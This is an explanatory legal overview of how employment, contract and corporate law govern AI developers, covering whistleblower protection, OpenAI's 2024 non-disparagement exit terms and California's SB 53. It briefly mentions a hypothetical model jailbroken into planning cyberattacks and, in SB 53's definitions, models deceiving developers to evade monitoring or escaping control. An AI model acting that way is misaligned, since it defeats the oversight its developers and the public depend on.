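# The law on how AI developers hire, dismiss and govern themselves

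## How employment and company law apply to an AI developer

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, are employers and corporations, and most of the law on how they hire, dismiss and govern themselves is older than they are. Employment law limits whom they may refuse to hire and whom they may dismiss. Contract law determines which promises they can obtain from staff, including promises to stay silent. Company law determines who has the power to make decisions. Since 2025 a few legislatures have added rules specifically for AI developers, but these build on the general law and are hard to understand without it. Much of that general law is Californian because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

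Employees' ability to speak without reprisal is unusually important in the AI industry. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the people who helped to build a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. They also note that, when they wrote, the United States mostly did not require safety testing, audits or incident reports.

### At-will employment and its exceptions

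Employment in the United States is at will by default, meaning that either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. California codifies this rule in section 2922 of its Labor Code. *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* (Glick, 2015) explains that an employer may dismiss someone for no reason, or for an arbitrary or irrational one. An AI developer may therefore dismiss a researcher for being right or wrong about a safety question, unless an exception to the at-will rule applies.

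An employment contract may include an implied promise about when the employer will dismiss the employee. If the facts show such a promise, it overrides the at-will rule. In a case the California Supreme Court decided in 1988, an executive named Daniel Foley claimed that his employer had broken a promise of this kind.

Anti-discrimination law applies far more widely. The EEOC's *Federal Laws Prohibiting Job Discrimination Questions And Answers*, a guide from the agency that enforces the main federal statutes, lists the traits that an employer may not hold against an applicant or employee: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, genetic information, and age if 40 or over. The list does not include a person's opinion on whether a model is safe to release. Most of these statutes cover private employers with 15 or more staff, and the age law covers those with 20 or more. They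 also forbid retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming a worker for filing a charge, helping an investigation or opposing discrimination. In most cases, workers must file a charge with the agency before they can sue, and must do so within 180 days, or 300 where a state or local law covers the same complaint.

Legislatures have passed other anti-retaliation statutes piecemeal, each protecting particular kinds of conduct. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* has more than sixty entries, including ones for volunteer firefighters, organ donors and employees who disclose their wages. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects complaints about unsafe working conditions, but only if the danger is in the employee's own work or workplace, so it is poorly suited to complaints about a model that endangers strangers.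 Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, fits better because it protects reports of lawbreaking in any industry.

Judges added their own exception, the claim of wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Its leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980). Gordon Tameny alleged that the oil company Arco dismissed him after 15 years for refusing to pressure independent petrol stations to join a price-fixing scheme. Arco recorded the reason as incompetence. The company conceded that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime, but argued that the employee could sue only for breach of contract. The court held that the employee can sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, because the duty not to punish such a refusal comes from the law and not from any promise in the contract. In a tort case, a court may award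 punitive damages on top of compensation.

The California Supreme Court set out the limits of this narrow exception in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998). Richard Green inspected parts for a supplier to Boeing. Over two years he complained to managers and the company's president that the firm was shipping parts that had failed inspection. In 1991 the firm shut down its night shift and dismissed him, but kept some less experienced inspectors. The court let his suit go forward. It said such claims arise when an employee refuses to break a statute, performs a statutory duty, exercises a constitutional or statutory right, or reports a statutory violation for the public's benefit. The policy at stake must be fundamental, concern the public and already exist at the time of the dismissal. It must also be "tethered" to a constitutional or statutory provision or, as the court added in this case,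 to regulations that carry out a statute. Green needed only a reasonable suspicion that his employer had broken the law, not proof.

For AI developers, the most important part of the opinion is the court's restatement that employees cannot use the tort to enforce an employer's own policies. Foley had lost his tort claim for a related reason. He had told management about his supervisor's history of embezzlement, and the court thought this served only the employer's private interest. Green's complaints concerned internal inspection procedures, but federal aviation rules required manufacturers to have them. When a developer dismisses a researcher for objecting that it has ignored its own safety policy, the researcher's position is roughly Foley's if the policy is voluntary, but closer to Green's if a statute requires it.

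### Four questions for a whistleblower law

A whistleblower statute has to specify whom it protects, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what they can recover if their employer punishes them for reporting. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls these personal scope, material scope, channels and remedies. A report that meets the statute's conditions is a protected disclosure. Under Section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces in full, a whistleblower's protection depends heavily on each of these four elements.

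It protects employees, including those the employer suspects of having reported something or of being about to, but not contractors. LawAI considers this a serious omission for AI, because developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* recommends that a law for the industry also cover contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns.

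The report must concern a violation of a state or federal statute, or non-compliance with a local, state or federal rule. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it often is for safety staff. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation.

The permitted recipients are government and law enforcement agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list excludes journalists and outside evaluators (independent bodies that test developers' models). In 1998 the section still covered only reports to public agencies, so Green, who had complained only inside his company, had to rely on the tort.

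An employee who wins can recover damages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. California's notice to employees, as posted by Foothill College (*Whistleblower Posting Notice*), also lists reinstatement and lost wages. The burden of proof favours the employee more than in many employment cases. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide, reports that in *Lawson v. PPG* the state's supreme court told judges to apply California's own test instead of the federal courts' usual one. Under California's test, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The penalty is too small to matter much to a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so any deterrent effect the section has on such a company comes from the prospect of damages in a lawsuit.

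### Dangers that break no law

Both section 1102.5 and the public-policy tort depend on illegality. They protect an employee who reasonably but mistakenly believes the company broke a rule, but only if the rule exists. AI developers often work in areas without rules. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They wrote that whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

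Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company that trains a model that beats its rivals' latest releases. A routine internal evaluation finds that the model will plan and execute cyberattacks after some jailbreaking (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). These attacks could do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and publicly misstates the test results. An employee confidentially gives the real results to a government agency, and the company fires the employee. If a disaster followed, an enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits what the company did. Until then, it is very uncertain that the company has broken any law, so it is doubtful that the employee has any claim. California's SB 53, which the governor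 signed a few months after they wrote, narrows this gap in whistleblower protection, but it covers reports of dangers that break no law only when the potential harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Legislatures are slow, and courts can also take years to settle whether something is legal. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999, when no one was sure it was legal. By the time courts had decided, new services with slightly different technology had appeared. Lower courts held that those were lawful, until the US Supreme Court overturned those rulings in 2005. An employee who has to decide this week whether to report something cannot wait that long for an answer.

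Legislators have dealt with the same problem elsewhere by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and railway workers may report hazardous conditions. New York extends similar protection to employees generally. Since many AI developers publish a safety policy, a law could instead protect reports that a developer has broken its own policy. LawAI argues that a law limited to such breaches would lead companies to write weaker policies, because stricter ones would expose them to more complaints.

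A test based on danger also has drawbacks. The California court tied the tort to statutes partly so that employers would know in advance which dismissals would make them liable. A danger test would make that harder to know, because people can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous. Bullock and Arnold also worry that a law drawn too broadly would let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a competitor. They favour protecting only reports of serious and specific dangers, made inside the company or to the appropriate officials. That would exclude warnings to the press, and probably the more speculative fears about future systems that set some AI researchers apart from whistleblowers in other industries.

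### What it costs to speak

A good legal claim helps an employee only at the end of a dispute, and they have to consider their contract long before that. Non-disclosure agreements, which bind staff to keep company information secret, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, are common in the technology industry and often worded broadly enough to cover a report to a regulator. Courts might well refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower. But the threat of a lawsuit can still keep employees quiet, because they would have to pay for a lawyer and live with the uncertainty even if the lawsuit failed.

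Trade secrets are a harder problem because the employer may be in the right. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secret information. At an AI developer, that information could make up much of a safety report, such as test results for an unreleased model or details of how the company trained it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity from trade secret claims to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. Again, an employee who reports a danger without suspecting a violation is not protected.

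Equity gives employees even more to lose. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which typically vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Dismissal stops the vesting. If the company's shares do not trade on an exchange, even a former employee may need the company's cooperation to sell vested equity. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, recounts that OpenAI initially made equity worth about $1.7 million conditional on a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, complying with a non-disparagement agreement. The equity was worth about 170 times the maximum penalty for one violation of section 1102.5.

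An employee who signs an arbitration agreement on joining a company gives up the right to a judge and jury and must take most later claims to a private arbitrator, usually behind closed doors and with little chance of appeal. California tried to stop employers from making this a condition of employment in section 432.6 of its Labor Code, but the Federal Arbitration Act preempts, or overrides, the section for agreements the act covers. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, an injunction now prevents the state's Labor Commissioner from enforcing the section against those agreements. Colleagues and legislators learn little from closed hearings, and arbitration gives judges fewer chances to decide how the whistleblower statutes apply to AI.

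### Who decides inside the company

A manager usually carries out a dismissal, but company law determines who can overrule the manager. In an American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints, supervises and can remove the chief executive and other senior officers, who run the business day to day, including hiring and firing. Shareholders ordinarily cannot give the officers orders, but they can replace the directors. A shareholder's voting power does not always match their financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, provides for a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits, which the founders' company will hold.

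Directors' fiduciary duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and their duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision. They examine a transaction much more closely when a powerful person is on both sides of it, and boards try to protect themselves by leaving the decision to directors with no stake in it. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports, for example, that in October 2026 Musk, who leads both SpaceX and Tesla, called a merger a "good idea" and each board set up a special committee.

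Shareholders are the main people who can sue over a breach of these duties, and companies try to limit those suits. When the rocket company SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, it adopted terms that prohibit class actions and steer shareholder disputes to Texas's Business Court and to arbitration. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said someone would certainly challenge the arrangement in court. Employees have no general right to sue over a director's breach of duty, but the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline accepts reports about breaches of fiduciary responsibility.

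Directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty to the company and, through it, to the shareholders' financial interest. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News republished, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, his offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. A sale is the extreme case, and in everyday business directors have plenty of room to spend money on safety if they can connect it to the company's long-term interest.

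A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic is one under Delaware law, which also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. A board with such a charter could turn down a high bid from a buyer it distrusted. The duty to balance is loose, however. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The reporter, Barbara Ortutay, adds that a public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than profit, and that the form gives more power to the board than to the shareholders. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the stated benefit, because Delaware allows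 only shareholders who together hold a minimum stake to do so. A dismissal that conflicts with the company's mission is not illegal for that reason, since a mission in a charter, like an internal safety policy, is not a statute.

A charity has no shareholders. It may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Because there are no owners who could sue the directors, the state attorney general is mainly responsible for holding them to that purpose.

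OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its operating business is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Few public benefit corporations have traded on a stock exchange, and those that do, such as the spectacles seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are conventional listed corporations. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market debut, but the motto was not legally binding. xAI is part of SpaceX, also a conventional corporation, which raised $75 billion in its June 2026 stock market offering, according to *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026). Once a company is listed, employees who report securities fraud may be protected by the federal Sarbanes-Oxley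 Act, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes.

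## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the limits on buying silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people leaving the company to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The promise covered opinions as well as secrets, and it bound people whether or not they had anything to report to a regulator.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

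OpenAI paid its staff largely in profit participation units, which gave them a claim on future profits. The company was private, so employees could usually sell their units only at tender offers, occasional sales that OpenAI organised. When employees joined, they signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including vested ones. In a general release, an employee normally gives up any legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date.

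Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed these terms on 17 May 2024. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Piper's report that former employees would break the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed. Bullock and Arnold add that it would have barred them from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts.

Documents that Vox published a few days later showed how OpenAI pressured people to sign. In two cases the company gave them seven days. It told one person who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". When another refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and threatened to exclude him from future tender offers instead. The holding company's founding documents gave OpenAI sole discretion over who could take part in those sales. Units that cannot be sold are worth little to their owner, so the new threat was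 nearly as serious as the old one.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, describes what followed. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had declined to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Some news outlets valued it as high as $2 million. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

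OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even from people who refused to sign. Kokotajlo therefore did not have to lose the money he had risked. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) attribute the reversal to press coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection".

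Altman also wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have. But his signature was on the holding company's documents of April 2023, which contained it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Executives sometimes sign documents they have not read closely, so the signatures do not establish what either man knew. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then, Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

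OpenAI later removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written after the company began emailing releases, noted how few people had publicly confirmed receiving one. AIWI counts five who have, and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the clauses.

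### Whether the terms were enforceable

OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them. As Bullock and Arnold point out, its promises did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms, and another developer could propose similar ones. How enforceable such terms would be depends on which clause a former employee challenges.

The demand for a new promise in return for vested equity looks weakest. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, which lawyers call consideration. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post by a lawyer, argues that OpenAI gave nothing. An employer can usually impose new terms on at-will staff because it offers continued employment in exchange, but people who were leaving had no job to keep, and they already owned their vested units. The lawyer, who was not licensed in California and had not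 seen the contracts, identified two ways the agreement might still be valid. The original employment contract might have defined "general release" broadly enough to include a ban on criticism. Or OpenAI might have offered something small in return, such as a promise not to disparage the employee, which could be enough because courts do not require both sides to give equal value. The mutual agreements that OpenAI left in force would be valid on this second ground.

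Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code voids a release that an employer demands before it pays wages it already owes. A former employee could also argue under this section that vested units are earned wages, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat profit units in a private company that way.

The lifetime ban on criticism conflicts with a different California statute, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, which legislators extended in 2021 through the Silenced No More Act. Under it, an employer may not use a separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause that limits what a person can say about workplace conditions is unenforceable unless it states that it does not prevent such disclosures. The section would also make a ban on mentioning the agreement hard to defend if the agreement itself was unlawful. Employers must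 tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's deadline of seven calendar days was close to this minimum, since seven calendar days usually include five business days.

Like section 1102.5, the statute does not cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. It also lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent the safety disclosures it protects, but it was not yet in force when people left OpenAI in 2024.

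Offering the exit agreements might itself have broken federal labour law. The National Labor Relations Board enforces the right of most private-sector employees to act together over pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to 11 employees it was permanently laying off, on condition that they kept the terms secret and did not disparage the hospital. The Board held that offering those terms was illegal, whether or not anyone signed, because they would discourage employees from exercising their rights. This reversed two of its own decisions from 2020. The ruling does not protect supervisors or managers. Because it concerns employees' rights over their own working conditions, it would cover a complaint about the exit agreement more readily than a warning about an AI model. The Board can order an employer to withdraw unlawful terms but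 cannot fine it.

*McLaren Macomb* has since lost some of its force. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew earlier guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. Only the Board or a court can overturn the decision itself, but an employee who relies on it needs a general counsel willing to bring the case.

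### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling its staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. This rule, Rule 21F-17, covers private companies, and the SEC does not have to show that the contract silenced anyone. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the contractor KBR paid $130,000 over confidentiality statements it had used in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the statements had stopped from reporting. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required employees to give up the financial awards the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

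Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC in 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July in which they asked the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce its rules. According to the letter, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and its agreements required staff to waive whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If OpenAI's agreements did contain those last two requirements, they closely resembled the terms that had cost KBR and Monolith money.

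An employee could invoke the rule if they believed that OpenAI had misled investors about the safety of its models, but not if they thought only that a model was dangerous. The rule is therefore narrower than the AI safety framing in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the press release that announced the complaint.

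OpenAI replied, in a statement carried by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. Outsiders could not check this at the time because the company did not publish the policy until October. Five senators wrote to Altman in July. On 1 August a sixth senator, Chuck Grassley (2024), asked him whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements, how often staff had sought permission to speak to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. AIWI found no public information on whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it could have investigated and closed the matter without announcing it.

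### The "right to warn" and the case for confidentiality

Kokotajlo helped to organise the open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of its 13 signatories came from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
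2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

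The fourth commitment is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that employees should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but wrote that staff should stay free to go to the public until then. They did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed. If employees decide, the company has to trust each of them with its confidential information. But the commitment is worth little in exactly the cases that worried the signatories if the company decides.

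OpenAI told reporters that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. OpenAI (2026) makes a fuller case for confidentiality in introducing its whistleblower policy. The company distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, and says that its technology's implications for US national security are a reason to keep forbidding the latter, except in protected disclosures. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear that their findings would reveal trade secrets.

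These concerns are reasonable, and the signatories largely conceded them. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) praised SB 1047, an earlier California bill, for letting companies redact sensitive information and protecting only disclosures to government officials. The disagreement is over how much information deserves protection. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Companies' agreements usually cover both. But neither trade secrets nor national security can justify a non-disparagement agreement, because a former employee can criticise a company without revealing anything. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement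 clause and kept its confidentiality agreements, which suggests it did not need the clause to protect its secrets.

### Policies and exit terms since 2024

OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German group campaigning for publication, reported that no other leading developer had done so by July 2025, naming Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private. AIWI reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had shared details of its policy and committed to publishing it.

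OpenAI revised its own policy that month, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the result the most comprehensive among frontier developers. As written, OpenAI's policy (2026) is broader than section 1102.5 in two ways. It covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and it protects good-faith concerns that a model could harm people even if nobody has broken a law. One example it gives is a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety policy. Staff may report to government bodies without telling the company first.

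The policy meets only part of what the signatories asked for. OpenAI's compliance team runs the anonymous hotline, so even an employee who distrusts the company has to go through that team to reach the board that way. When someone escalates a safety concern, the team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says this check is not a formal investigation. The policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Staff in the European Union have some protection for going public, in limited circumstances set by EU law.

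An employee also might not be able to enforce the policy in court. AIWI warns that the policy's ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. The public-policy tort would not help, since it does not enforce an employer's own rules. An employee might argue that the policy was an implied promise of the kind Daniel Foley alleged, but would have to prove that OpenAI made such a promise.

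Exit terms have changed less evenly. In July 2024, after people began to discuss similar clauses at Anthropic, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce existing ones. Employers usually do not already owe severance pay, so the argument that OpenAI gave nothing in return would not have worked against such an agreement. The Future of Life Institute scores companies on whether they say publicly that their contracts cannot block safety whistleblowing. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A zero means that the company has disclosed no such protection, though its contracts may still include one.

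Google DeepMind still had lifetime non-disparagement clauses in some London contracts in November 2026, when the Washington Post reported on them. Google said that it did not enforce the clauses against former employees and had changed its terms for new hires (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). Staff wanted the company to remove them from existing contracts too. Dozens had joined an internal discussion of the clauses, and one employee said that if Google could not enforce them, their purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). The dispute had grown after Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer, publicly criticised Google's cloud contract with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese,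 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force Google's change of position on former staff.

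## California's whistleblower protections for frontier AI staff

California now bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, even when the company has broken no law. The rule is in the state's Labor Code, in sections 1107 to 1107.2, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's legal database entry *California § 1107*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, added these sections and also required developers to publish safety information. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier sponsored a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

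SB 53 depends heavily on employees because it does not set up regular inspections of developers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, points out that enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

The whistleblower sections apply to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

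### Two tiers of protection

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, protects any employee of an AI developer who reports a violation of law. SB 53 left that section unchanged but gave employees much more to report by creating new legal duties for developers. A frontier developer must now publish a report with each new model, avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

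A large frontier developer that breaches its published framework now also breaches state law. A researcher who objects to the breach can therefore point to a legal rule, as Richard Green could and Daniel Foley could not. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so their staff gain less.

Only a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

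- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

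It is unclear how many people this definition covers. As LawAI explains, it might include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until it does, employees near the boundary won't know whether they are covered.

Section 1107.1 protects only covered employees who make a disclosure. Section 1102.5, as FindLaw reproduces it, also protects people whom the employer suspects of reporting, people who refuse to take part in a violation, and relatives of a whistleblower. A safety researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous but lawful release therefore has no claim under section 1107.1. If the researcher instead reports the danger, a spouse who works at the same company has no claim under that section either, but would have one under section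 1102.5 if the researcher had reported a violation of law.

Section 1107.1 is stronger than section 1102.5 in two other respects. Section 1102.5 forbids rules and policies that prevent disclosures, but only section 1107.1 mentions contracts. Section 1107.1 would therefore apply directly to an exit agreement like OpenAI's if the agreement stopped a covered employee from going to the attorney general. Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets, which section 1107.1 lacks. This matters because a useful warning about an unreleased model will often contain trade secrets.

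### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

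The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of such a risk. The employee does not have to be right, but a general fear that a company is moving too fast would probably not be specific enough.

SB 53 excludes a risk, whatever its size, if it comes from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, or if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so it does not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

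SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy term in a military contract could override an employee's right to report. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had partnerships with the Department of Defense by the time SB 53 passed.

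SB 53 protects covered employees who report catastrophic risks before any harm occurs, because it defines those risks by what could foreseeably happen. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that the bill protects employees only after harm has occurred. The confusion comes from the statute's list of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm. That list determines which employees are protected and what companies must report to the state, but it does not limit which catastrophic dangers a covered employee may report. The criticism is largely fair for smaller dangers. If a model might kill ten people, SB 53 gives no one at the company a right to report that danger in advance unless the company has also violated the law.

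### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must send their own incident reports to that office. Any employee may still report a violation of law to the office, because section 1102.5 allows reports to any government agency.

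Some of these terms are vague. Luskin asks whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The question about Congress is serious, since an employee might reasonably report a national danger to a senator. Which attorney general is meant should make little difference, because the US attorney general would be a federal authority anyway.

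Covered employees may use the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

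It is unclear what the attorney general could do with a report that a company is endangering people without breaking the law. LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee's report could therefore be fully protected and still lead to no action.

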